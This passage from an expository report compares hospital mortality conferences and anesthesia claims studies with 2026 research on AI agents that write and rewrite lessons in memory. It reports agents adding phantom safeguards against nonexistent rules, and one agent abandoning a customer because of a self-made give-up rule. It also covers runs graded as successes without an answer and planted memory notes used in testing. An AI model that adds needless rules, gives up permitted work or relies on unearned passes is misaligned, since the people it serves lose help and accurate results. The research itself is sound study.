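| Evaluated at least informally | 73 | 26% |
| Evaluated with an audit or a measured indicator | 35 | 12% |

These departments carried out three-quarters of their planned changes within a year, at least in part, which is respectable, but they formally tested only about one action in eight. By the US military's standard, most of their lessons were only "lessons observed", because nobody checked whether the change had removed the problem. Only eight conferences (14%) routinely revisited earlier decisions.

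Of the 59 conferences, 54 (91%) looked for failures, but 25 (42%) searched thoroughly for underlying factors and only three used a structured method to do so. Participants discussed clinical practice in 91% of conferences and communication or organization in 49%.

François and colleagues scored each conference by adding up the points earned by its actions. Each action could earn up to six points: one for a person in charge, one for a timeline, up to two for completion and up to two for evaluation. Conferences with higher totals more often used a standard format with slides (81% against 29%) and more often kept a record of their decisions (94% against 57%). Only these two differences remained after a strict correction for testing many features at once.

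The total measures activity, not how much an action helps patients. A poster reminding staff to wash their hands would earn all six points if somebody took charge of it, put it up on schedule and audited the result. A half-finished redesign of the drug storage room, with a person in charge and a timeline but no evaluation yet, would earn three. A conference could also raise its total by producing many small actions. Because the researchers found many of the actions in documents, departments that recorded their decisions would score higher even if they changed no more than the others.

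Some departments now make far more changes than they used to. A group in Ottawa, Canada, developed a model with careful case selection, structured analysis and a formal way to send problems to a quality committee. According to Churchill and colleagues, the hospital made 45 policy changes after adopting the model, compared with none before. The same group also designed the scale for judging how well departments followed the model, so outside evidence would be useful.

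### Weak and strong corrective actions

Patient safety specialists rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering and choosing to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed a widely used ranking, and the National Patient Safety Foundation included a version in its 2015 guide *RCA2*.

| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaker | Warnings, reminders, training, new written policies, double checks |
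| Intermediate | Checklists, software improvements, more staff, removing packages that look alike |
| Stronger | Changes to rooms or equipment that make the error difficult, standard equipment, simpler procedures |

Suppose a nurse connects a feeding tube to a patient's intravenous line. The hospital can send a memo telling everyone to be careful, which may help until people forget it or a new nurse arrives. It can require a colleague to check each connection, although a tired colleague may not check carefully. Or it can buy feeding tubes whose connectors do not fit intravenous lines, which makes the mistake difficult even at the end of a night shift.

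François and colleagues sorted the 282 French actions by the kind of problem they addressed, which gives a rough idea of their strength. The largest group, 72 actions, created or amended checklists, protocols and policies. Another 31 made protocols and decision aids easier to find, and 32 provided training. These three groups make up 48% of the actions. Only 28 actions, or 10%, provided equipment or adapted the physical environment, the two categories closest to redesign. The rest included better leadership, access to services and reviews of the medical literature. The categories do not match the ranking exactly, since a checklist is stronger than a policy and some new equipment changes very little.

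A smaller study from Morocco, which Samost-Williams and colleagues include in their review, has a similar pattern. Its ten cancer surgery cases led to nine proposals for protocols, two for better communication, and one each for education, a technical change and a research project.

Departments may choose weak actions for good reasons. A group of doctors can rewrite a protocol within a week, but may need administrators to approve new equipment or rebuild a room. Some respondents to the French survey complained that administrators were not involved. The ranking is also a rule of thumb, since a good checklist may work better than a badly designed machine, and new equipment can introduce new errors.

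Weak actions are also easy to accumulate. A conference that adds a protocol after every complication could create the same kind of clutter as the telecom company whose project reviews kept adding checks. Counting policy changes as successes, as in Ottawa, would make the buildup harder to notice.

An AI agent's stored lesson is more like a reminder than a redesigned connector, because it works only if the agent retrieves and follows it. Removing the agent's permission to delete a database prevents the deletion even if the agent does neither.

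### What happened to patients

Most research on these conferences does not measure their effects on patients. *Measuring What Matters at Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Verhagen, de Vos et al., 2022) reviewed 43 studies and found that 29 used surveys. Researchers measured participants' experiences, features of the meeting, medical knowledge, actions for improvement and clinical outcomes, but had no agreed way to combine these measures. More recent work also has this gap. For example, *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) tested a standard template by rating the quality of presentations.

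Reviews also offer advice on running a conference. *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference* (Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard, 2023) emphasizes preparation, a balance between presentation and discussion, formal channels for improvement, and a culture of safety. The advice is sensible, but *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* (Steel, Janda and colleagues, 2024) found too little evidence to establish a best practice. Thirteen of its 16 studies were surveys. The review excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so it can't show whether conferences help patients.

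A few studies did report better outcomes. Xiong and colleagues describe an intensive care study in which cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. In another study, after a surgical department began reporting cases rigorously, deaths fell by 40% over four years. Samost-Williams and colleagues describe a hospital whose heart surgery rating rose from one star to three.

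These improvements are large, but the conferences may not have caused them. The intensive care unit introduced an audit of patients along with its conference, and the heart surgery program started its meetings as part of a wider improvement project. Both studies compared a hospital with its own past. A hospital that starts a conference after an unusually bad year will probably improve the next year anyway, and surgical techniques and the mix of patients also change over time. None of the seven studies that Samost-Williams and colleagues reviewed had a control group.

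François and colleagues note that other studies found no improvement in patients' outcomes, probably because the events were too rare. A simple calculation shows how serious this problem is. Suppose a complication affects 1% of patients and a conference reduces it to 0.8%, a worthwhile improvement of a fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about

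7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.008 × 0.992) / 0.002² ≈ 35,000

patients before the conference began and another 35,000 after. A department that treats 5,000 patients a year would need seven years of data on each side, and much else would change in that time. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that conferences fail, just as participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that they work.

### Pooling rare disasters in anesthesia

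A hospital's conference is also a poor place to learn from very rare events. If an anesthetic disaster happens once in 50,000 operations, a hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year will see one about every five years. Its staff may reasonably treat each one as a freak accident. Specialists who pool cases from many hospitals can check whether the cases have something in common.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists started its Closed Claims Project in the mid-1980s. Anesthesiologists visit insurance companies, read the files of malpractice claims that have been settled or dropped, and record each case on a standard form. Insurers have already gathered medical records, expert opinions and statements from the people involved, so the project does not depend on doctors volunteering their mistakes.

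*Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan, Posner and colleagues, 1990) analyzed 1,541 claims. Breathing problems accounted for 522 of them (34%), and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. Most of these cases involved one of three problems: too little air reached the lungs, the anesthesiologist put the breathing tube into the esophagus instead of the windpipe, or inserting the tube was difficult.

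Two devices can reveal such problems early. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, which quickly shows whether the tube is in the windpipe. In *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, Tinker, Dull and colleagues (1989) asked reviewers whether additional monitoring would have prevented the injuries in 1,097 claims. They said yes for 346, about 32%, and thought the two devices together could have prevented 93% of those.

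Anesthesia became much safer over the following decades, and the project often gets some of the credit. The argument is that claims revealed a pattern, which led to monitoring standards that saved lives. The evidence for each step is mixed.

The timing weakens the case that claims analysis led to the first monitoring standards. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted standards in 1985, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national ones in October 1986, before the project published these analyses. The project could more easily have influenced later changes, such as the society's decision to require pulse oximetry from 1990. Its early data may also have reached committee members before publication. But anesthesiologists were already studying accidents in other ways, manufacturers were selling better monitors, and expensive lawsuits gave everyone a reason to act.

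The reviewers' estimates are also vulnerable to outcome bias, which members of the project tested. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists 21 case descriptions. Some read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with all other details the same. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings calling the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Knowing that a patient died could similarly make reviewers too confident that another monitor would have prevented the death.

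The best experimental evidence on pulse oximetry comes from a Danish trial, *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients* (Moller, Johannessen and colleagues, 1993), which randomly assigned patients to surgery with or without an oximeter. Staff detected low blood oxygen in 7.9% of patients with the device and 0.4% of those without it. Yet 10.0% of the patients with an oximeter had complications after surgery, against 9.4% of the others, and deaths were about equal. Eighty percent of the anesthesiologists said they felt more secure with the device. A 2014 Cochrane review, *Pulse Oximetry for Perioperative Monitoring*, combined this trial with four much smaller ones and still found no evidence that oximeters reduced complications or deaths.

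The trial makes a large effect on ordinary complications unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the rare disasters in the claims files. If a preventable anesthetic death happens once in 10,000 operations, we would expect only about one in each half of the trial, so even an oximeter that prevented every such death would not have produced a clear difference. The trial also tested oximetry alone, without the capnograph, which detects a misplaced tube most directly.

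Cheney, Posner and colleagues (2006), in *Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage*, found that the share of the project's claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 1975 to 2000, but the fall seemed unrelated to the spread of the two monitors. Better drugs, equipment and training may have contributed. The share can also fall because more people sue over minor injuries. And because the project has no count of the anesthetics doctors gave, researchers cannot use its data to calculate the risk to a patient, which Codman could do with his cards.

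One change in the claims does suggest that the monitors helped. After they came into use, breathing problems caused a smaller share of the deaths and brain injuries, and heart and circulation problems caused a larger share. Monitors that detect failed breathing would produce that change, while a general improvement in care would probably have reduced both kinds of problems.

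## AI agents that draw lessons from luck and from their own mistakes

Anesthesiologists judged identical care more harshly when they read that the patient's injury was permanent. An AI agent that writes a lesson after a run also knows how the run ended, and if it misjudges the run, the lesson can carry that error into later tasks. Researchers have tested this with lessons drawn from chance results and from agents' real mistakes. Some models made worse choices because of a bad lesson, while others almost never did.

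### A good choice that fails by chance

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 synthetic worlds, each a routine task such as sending invoices or rebuilding a search index. Two tools can do the task at the same cost, and a log shows how often each has worked. In a sample world, one tool succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs (84%) and the other in 145 of 240 (60%). The test then has three steps:

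1. A script describes the previous run, in which an agent read the log and called one of the tools. The experimenter assigns the result, so the better tool may fail because of a passing server error.
2. A language model reads the script and writes a lesson. It follows ReasoningBank's published instructions, almost unchanged, which differ for successes and failures.
3. A fresh session of the same model sees the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory. It names the tool it would call first in the next run.

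One more failure is very weak evidence, because it changes the better tool's record from 202 successes in 240 to 202 in 241, which is still 84%. In every world, the better tool would stay clearly better after any single result.

Nakayashiki published the plan before running the experiment, then collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models on October 9, 2026. After the better tool failed by chance, models whose memory held a lesson written from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. The rate was 0.4% with an irrelevant note instead, and also 0.4% with a lesson written from a success of the better tool.

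The irrelevant note matters because a model might avoid a tool that has just failed even without a lesson. The main measure therefore compares how much the previous result changed the choice with a lesson and with an irrelevant note. In percentages of runs that chose the worse tool, it is

(lesson after failure − lesson after success) − (irrelevant note after failure − irrelevant note after success)

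= (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points,

with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. This looks like outcome bias, although the study does not identify the mechanism. When models read the same failure lesson after a successful run, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The lesson misled them only in combination with news of the failure. No model saw a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so the advice may have done less of the damage than the reminder.

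One example shows how a reasonable lesson can mislead. A backup tool that had worked in 309 of 365 runs failed in one run, and Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one tool fails, an agent should switch to the other in the same run. In the next run, the model cited this advice and started with the other tool, which had worked in only 196 of 365 runs, even though nothing had failed yet. The lesson would have done no harm if the model had followed its condition. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't separate the effects of bad writing from those of careless reading.

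### When switching tools is clearly a mistake

In half of the worlds, the log also included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. The effect was 4.2 percentage points in those worlds and 18.1 in the others, so the worlds without the statement accounted for about four-fifths of the average effect.

If failures are independent, switching to the worse tool is a mistake. But if the models aren't told this, a failure in the last run could mean the tool is down today, and trying the other one is a defensible guess. The 11.6% therefore overstates how often the models clearly erred. Still, the lesson added no evidence in either case, because the models could already see the log and the failure. With an irrelevant note, they nearly always stayed with the better tool.

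Averages also hide large differences between models. The table shows how often the six most affected models chose the worse tool after a chance failure. The last two columns show the results under two changed writing instructions.

| Model | Irrelevant note | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, with a note on judging decisions | Lesson, one instruction for all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
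| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0.0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| All 11 models | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

For the other five models, the effect was reliably below 10 percentage points, a threshold set in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the runs counted in the main measure. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna chose it after a chance failure in 13 and 8 of the 256 worlds, respectively, so an effect below the threshold is not always zero. In one world, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure "does not show the selection was wrong" and advised staying with the better tool.

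The experiment also included a planted note that told the model to use the worse tool without giving a reason. Kimi K3 never followed it, and Grok 4.7 chose the worse tool in only 4 of 1,024 answers. Yet both models' own lessons misled them in more than a tenth of worlds. A developer who tested an agent's memory only with planted commands would miss this weakness.

### Lucky successes and better instructions

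Lucky successes had almost no effect on the models' later choices. After the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it again in 0.4% of runs when given the resulting lesson and in 0.3% when given an irrelevant note. In the near-miss experiments, by contrast, people took more risk after a lucky escape, but the models had a long log of evidence against the worse tool in front of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception, choosing the worse tool in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none with the irrelevant note.

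Nakayashiki suggests that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why failures had more effect than successes. After a failure, the model is told to reflect on why the run failed and how to prevent it, which gives it little opportunity to attribute the failure to bad luck. The study did not test this explanation. The scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but not for choosing the worse one.

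A separate experiment makes the explanation more plausible. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models the records of a simple board game and asked them to add safeguards against failures. Every move was legal. When some games happened to repeat a square, the models added a safeguard against breaking a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs, compared with none of 60 when the records had no such pattern. One model produced 11 of the 15, so the problem may be uncommon. The false safeguards disappeared when the instructions no longer assumed that something had failed, but they returned, even with neutral instructions, when models worked in a loop that could add safeguards but never remove them.

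Both changed instructions in the table reduced the harm from chance failures. A three-sentence note telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound, lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%, but the study can't show which of these two changes helped. Neither instruction worked reliably for every model. For Mistral Large 4, the rate was slightly higher with the note and only slightly lower with the single instruction, and both differences could be due to chance.

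All the failures in this study were meaningless by design, but in practice a failure sometimes means that a tool has broken. An agent that is allowed to leave things unchanged may ignore bad luck but also take longer to notice real problems, and the study did not measure that delay. It also gave every model a log of hundreds of runs, which many working agents would not have.

### Lessons that recommend the mistake

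An agent can also store its own mistake as advice. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call this the self-confirmation trap in *Beyond Self-Reflection*. For example, an airline's rules might forbid customers to pay for booking changes with a travel certificate. An agent tries anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order and stores advice to reorder them and try again, so its lesson still recommends the forbidden payment. An accurate record of the rejection would not be a trap, because it would not include advice to try the payment again.

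*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) describes lessons about the wrong objects in old logs of Reflexion, whose agent retries the same task and writes reflections on its attempts. In one household task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although every attempt began with the correct instructions. In 16 tasks where the agent kept repeating its reflections, none of the 121 reflections named the right object.

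When a program extracted the failed actions from the log and gave them to the agent along with the task, 86% of reflections named the right object. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, compared with two without memory. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and most of these tasks were probably too hard for it whatever its notes contained. False lessons can therefore result from failure as well as cause it.

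### Separating the work from the review

Instead of giving one model every job, as ReasoningBank does, Zhu and colleagues divided the work in a method they call Execute-Distill-Verify:

1. Execute. Two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. Distill. A third model compares the four run records and proposes one to three lessons, including when each applies.
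3. Verify. The two models that did the task separately review each lesson. The system stores it only if both approve.

Three people then read stored lessons from retail customer-service tasks without knowing which method had produced them. They counted a lesson as a trap if it endorsed an error from the run.

| How the system wrote its lessons | Lessons that were traps |
|---|---|
| One model reflects on its own single run | 22% |
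| ReasoningBank, one run per task | 16% |
| ReasoningBank, comparing four runs by one model | 11% |
| Execute-Distill-Verify | 5% |

The paper does not report how many lessons these percentages cover, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to chance.

The researchers also tested the reviewers on a fixed set of proposed lessons, of which 80% were correct. Out of every 100 lessons, the two reviewers together would keep about 68, including only two or three wrong ones. A single reviewer would keep 77 to 80, including six to eight wrong ones. However, the stricter two-reviewer rule would discard about 14 of the 80 correct lessons.

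A second reviewer is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. One reviewer approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other approved 32%. If they made these mistakes independently, both would approve the same wrong lesson about 13% of the time (0.40 × 0.32). Both approved 12% of the wrong lessons, so there is no sign in this set that they tended to miss the same errors.

Wrong lessons also affected later work. In selected cases where the search function had picked a trap, Zhu and colleagues ran the agent 60 times each with the original lesson, without it, and with a corrected version.

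| Lesson in memory | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Even with no lesson, the agent made the mistake in 30% of runs, which may explain why the mistake appeared in the earlier run. Correcting the lesson worked better than deleting it, because the agent then had a warning about a mistake it tends to make.

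Dividing the jobs also raised success rates, although no single part of the method explains the improvement. On retail tasks used to build its memory, the agent succeeded 82.2% of the time without memory, 86.0% with ReasoningBank's four-run version and 88.6% with the full new method. The new method reached 87.1% without the reviewers, and 86.6% to 87.1% with one model in every role, depending on the model. Adding two reviewers to ReasoningBank raised its score by only 0.4 points. The new method also led on tasks not used to build the memory, averaging 85.1% across three kinds of customer service, against 81.1% for ReasoningBank's four-run version and 76.4% without memory.

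The reviewers read the run records but never test a lesson. They work like the experienced technicians who checked Xerox's repair tips before release, except that the agent reviewers did the work under review and may defend their own mistakes.

### Lessons that repair one task but not the next

A lesson may help an agent with the task it came from but not help with others. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten models and three memory systems, including ReasoningBank, in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026). For each model, they chose tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory and learned only from failed runs, without seeing official verdicts or correct answers.

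With their new lessons, the agents solved some of the tasks they had failed before, but they rarely improved on new tasks, and some got worse. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, solved seven of 27 new tasks on a web forum before it began learning and two afterward. The average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, fell from 31% to 24% on new shopping tasks. Some agents did improve, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which rose from 22% to 32% on the shopping tasks with a system called SkillOpt. SkillOpt adopts a revision only if it improves results on separate test tasks, and its performance on new tasks also fluctuated less than the other two systems' did. Extending the learning to 800 tasks did not help.

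Three annotators traced how the agents turned failed runs into lessons. They found four kinds of error, and a lesson could contain several. The table gives rates for household tasks with Evo-Harness, a system that compiles lessons into strategies and procedures. The examples come from several kinds of task.

| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats part of the failure as a success | Praises an exhaustive search that used up the time | 30% | 21% |
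| Blames the wrong cause | Takes the filters on the wrong shop page as proof that it is the right page | 39% | 31% |
| Drops a condition | Turns "go back before a new search" into "always go back" | 32% | 26% |
| Gives harmful orders | Tells agents to give up after three failed explanations | 36% | 24% |

The exhaustive search comes from a task in which the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It checked all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. The lesson it drew was to check every container of one type before trying another, which is a clear case of the self-confirmation trap.

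The rule about giving up came from a phone-support task in which a customer could not find a setting, and it caused trouble later. In a later task, another customer asked which buttons to press. The agent was ready to give step-by-step directions, but it recalled the rule and transferred the customer to a human, leaving six required actions undone. In a second case, the agent confused the customer by describing internal commands as if they were items in the phone's menu, then treated that confusion as a reason to give up.

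When Zhao and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents got modestly better at repeating old tasks in all five setups tested. On new tasks, they still did no better than with an empty memory in four of the five. The lessons were correct but too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

In tests with Qwen3.5-27B, lessons from successful runs improved performance on new tasks more than giving the agent official verdicts on its failures or letting it go back to investigate them. Rocket-launching organizations learned more from failure than from success, but a launch failure usually brings in investigators with far more evidence than an agent has about its own run. The comparison between agents is also imperfect because the successful runs came from easier tasks than the failed ones.

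Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Hippo*. Their memory system, also called Hippo, has an agent attempt each task eight times and compare the attempts before writing a lesson. Lessons from tasks the agent failed every time raised success on later tasks by 3.3 percentage points. The gain was 13.0 points when most attempts had failed but at least one had succeeded, and 23.0 points when most had succeeded. A successful attempt gives the agent something to compare the failures with. Lessons from tasks it always failed may also be used on other very hard tasks, which would make those lessons look less useful.

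Lessons from failure are still useful when the same task returns. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) reports that 76.9% of an agent's repaired mistakes stayed repaired the next time it met the task, and 67.3% the time after that. For an agent that simply retried, the figures were 52.4% and 42.9%. An agent that runs the same few jobs every day may need little more than such lessons.

### A right answer that taught the wrong lesson

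An early version of Hippo produced a lesson from a task on WebArena's copy of GitLab, a site for sharing code. The task asked which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. There were none, so the correct answer was "N/A." The model that wrote the lesson had access to this answer, and it wrote that later agents should return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold.

The advice was literally correct, but it did not explain how to find the user's projects or check their stars, so an agent could use little of it except the answer. The agent retrieved the lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers named actual projects. It answered "N/A" anyway and failed each task in all eight attempts.

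A later version of Hippo wrote a more practical lesson: open the list of the user's own projects, sort it by stars and check the counts. The same three tasks and a fourth related one then succeeded in all eight attempts. By then, Song and colleagues had stopped letting the writer see the answer and stopped treating lucky successes as good examples. They do not isolate which change produced the better lesson, and other differences between the versions could also have contributed.

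Hippo's judge, a language model, flagged 412 of 7,937 accepted WebArena runs, or about 5%, as right for the wrong reasons. In 192 of them, the correct answer included "N/A" and the automatic grader accepted the run even though the agent had submitted no final answer. Two people checked a sample and confirmed 86 of its 94 flagged runs. Replacing the judge with plain success and failure labels lowered success rates by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on the website. This also removed the judge's explanations of failures, so not all of the loss comes from mistaking luck for skill.

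The GitLab case is compatible with Nakayashiki's experiment, in which lucky successes had almost no effect. The models in that experiment could check each lesson against a log of hundreds of runs. The GitLab agent had no such record and would have had to search the site to discover that "N/A" was wrong.

### When many runs agree on a wrong lesson

A lesson can be wrong even when several runs have independently produced it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a case in which many runs had produced the rule that an agent reading a long list page by page should continue until a page has fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the system returned five items at a time, so the agent concluded after the first page that the list was finished and failed a task it had solved without memory. A developer fixed the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit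 itself and continue until it reached an empty page. The runs agreed because they shared a mistaken assumption, so counting them made the rule look more reliable without testing it.

Researchers can instead test a lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares an agent with and without a new lesson on several groups of test cases, including tasks with the same pattern but different details. It reports that such tests can expose unsafe lessons before they are stored. The tests require suitable cases and extra runs, which not every developer will have. In the GitLab example, testing the lesson on any one of the three related tasks would probably have been enough.

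## AI agents that keep rewriting their lessons

Many memory systems keep editing their stored lessons, which can spoil a lesson that was sound when the agent stored it. After each task or batch of tasks, a model rereads the lessons, merges some, rewords others and deletes a few. Researchers who followed such systems over many updates found that the lessons usually helped at first, then helped less, and sometimes did harm. Keeping the original run records and testing lessons before storing them both limit the damage.

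### Lessons that help, then hurt

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested four published systems that rewrite lessons, including Agent Workflow Memory. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, an agent updated its memory after every four runs. Its score peaked around the 20th update and declined through the 100th, sometimes ending below its score without memory. In WebShop, a simulated online store, an agent succeeded on 64% of test tasks with lessons from eight runs but only 20% with lessons from 128, no better than without memory.

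Bad runs could explain such a decline, so Zhang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-5.4 correct solutions. They used puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids, and chose 19 that GPT-5.4 solved every time without memory. The model then went through the same puzzles repeatedly, updating its lessons after each one with the correct solution in view. After ten rounds it solved only about 54% of them. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body gives it as the success rate.)

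The puzzles were chosen because the model had solved all of them, so its score could only stay the same or fall, and chance may explain part of this drop. A fuller test used ten repeat runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes without memory.

| Memory | Average share solved in one run | Solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
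| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. Its results had become more predictable, perhaps because the lessons led it to try the same few approaches, much as quick conformity reduces the variety of beliefs in March's model. Chance probably explains some of the 11 failures, since a puzzle with a 10% success rate would go unsolved in ten new runs about 35% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the 20-point fall in the average by the tenth round.

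### One pass or many

The same records can produce good or bad lessons depending on whether the model reads them all at once or in small batches. When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons in a single pass over all 19 puzzles, it solved every one, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory. On ALFWorld's household tasks, agents scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower when their lessons came from small batches than when they came from one pass over the same records.

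The difference resembles two ways of summarizing a hundred accident reports. An editor can read them all and then write one summary, or revise a running summary as each report arrives. With a running summary, a detail the editor drops at the tenth report is still missing at the hundredth, even if later reports show that it mattered. An early mistake also affects how the editor reads the reports that follow.

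A working agent can't read all its experience at once because some of it hasn't happened yet. It could periodically rewrite its lessons from scratch, but only if it had kept the records, and each pass would take more computation than the last.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of updating causes the damage by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do after each puzzle, while keeping the batches and their order the same.

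| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the run records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step. Forbidding it raised the score by 20.8 points when the model could still delete lessons. But hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones raised it almost as much, by 20.0 points. Deleting lessons was useful, since a model that could add and delete did much better than one that could only add with the earlier lessons in view. Even the best lesson-writing version scored 6.6 points below the plain records, so the model lost some useful detail when it first turned a record into a lesson.

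### How good lessons go bad

Zhang and colleagues traced the damage to three causes: wrong grouping, lost conditions and overfitting.

Wrong grouping means the model draws one lesson from tasks that only look alike. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged puzzles of different types. It could tell the types apart if it had time. A model that was free to keep raw examples held some of all six types only after 71 updates and 568 examples. An agent that has to write a general rule after its first few tasks may therefore do so before it knows which tasks belong together.

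A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. Two of the household tasks are almost the same, but in one the agent must clean the object before putting it away. Lessons from one of these tasks became so general that they misled the agent on the other. In the previous section's experiments, agents often dropped a condition when they first wrote a lesson. Repeated rewriting gives them more chances to drop one, even when the original lesson was correct.

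Two agents worked through a sequence of 15 science tasks, one adding to a single memory throughout and the other starting a new memory for each task. A language model graded the entries. By its grades, the single memory gathered overly general lessons about five times as fast as the fresh ones, and useless entries about 20 times as fast. Both gaps widened over the sequence.

Overfitting happens when the agent's experience is too narrow. After many updates on puzzles that all required the same strategy, the agent still did well on exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the individual puzzles instead of the strategy.

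Sometimes a single entry causes much of the harm. In one WebShop memory, a routine made the agent keep clicking "Next" through pages of products when it should have clicked "Buy Now." Deleting that routine raised the agent's success rate.

### Do stronger models avoid the decline?

Better models might manage their memory more carefully, especially if they can decide what to change. Zhang and colleagues gave four models full control of their memory inside a coding agent, with each model's reasoning set to its maximum. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything they had stored.

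| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. According to the paper's caption, every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory score.

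Some decline from the best score is inevitable, because the researchers picked the best score afterward and a score that varies at random will be lower at most other points. If each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in other tests on this benchmark, a difference of ten percentage points is five puzzles. GLM 5.2's rise from 22% to 44% and back would be 11 puzzles each way, which is less likely to be chance.

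Prompt length does not seem to cause the decline. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, changed accuracy by less than four points. The researchers also used a program to search for better instructions, and it found some that recovered part of the loss by telling the agent to distrust its memory.

### Keeping the records

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, plain records of past runs usually worked at least as well as the lessons drawn from them. On household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory and 90% with all the records in its prompt. With four kinds of rewritten lessons, its success rate ranged from 58% to 85%. However, lessons beat every version of the records in two of seven combinations of model and benchmark.

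Some agents could also choose at each step whether to keep a record, delete something or write a lesson. These agents mostly kept records and wrote few lessons, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to turn every record into a lesson. Agents that weren't allowed to write lessons did about as well as those given the choice.

ReasoningBank's agent, by contrast, did better with lessons than with records of past runs. One likely reason is that ReasoningBank never rewrites its lessons. Another is that Zhang and colleagues chose useful records, such as correct solutions, while ReasoningBank's agent learns from its own runs, which vary in quality. A record of a bad run may be less useful than a lesson drawn from it. Records also accumulate until they no longer fit in a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary.

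*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how keeping records indiscriminately affected three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about patient records, another planned a car's path, and the third identified attacks on a network. Each retrieved one to four similar past tasks to use as examples. In all three, the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the stored answer, a pattern the researchers call experience-following.

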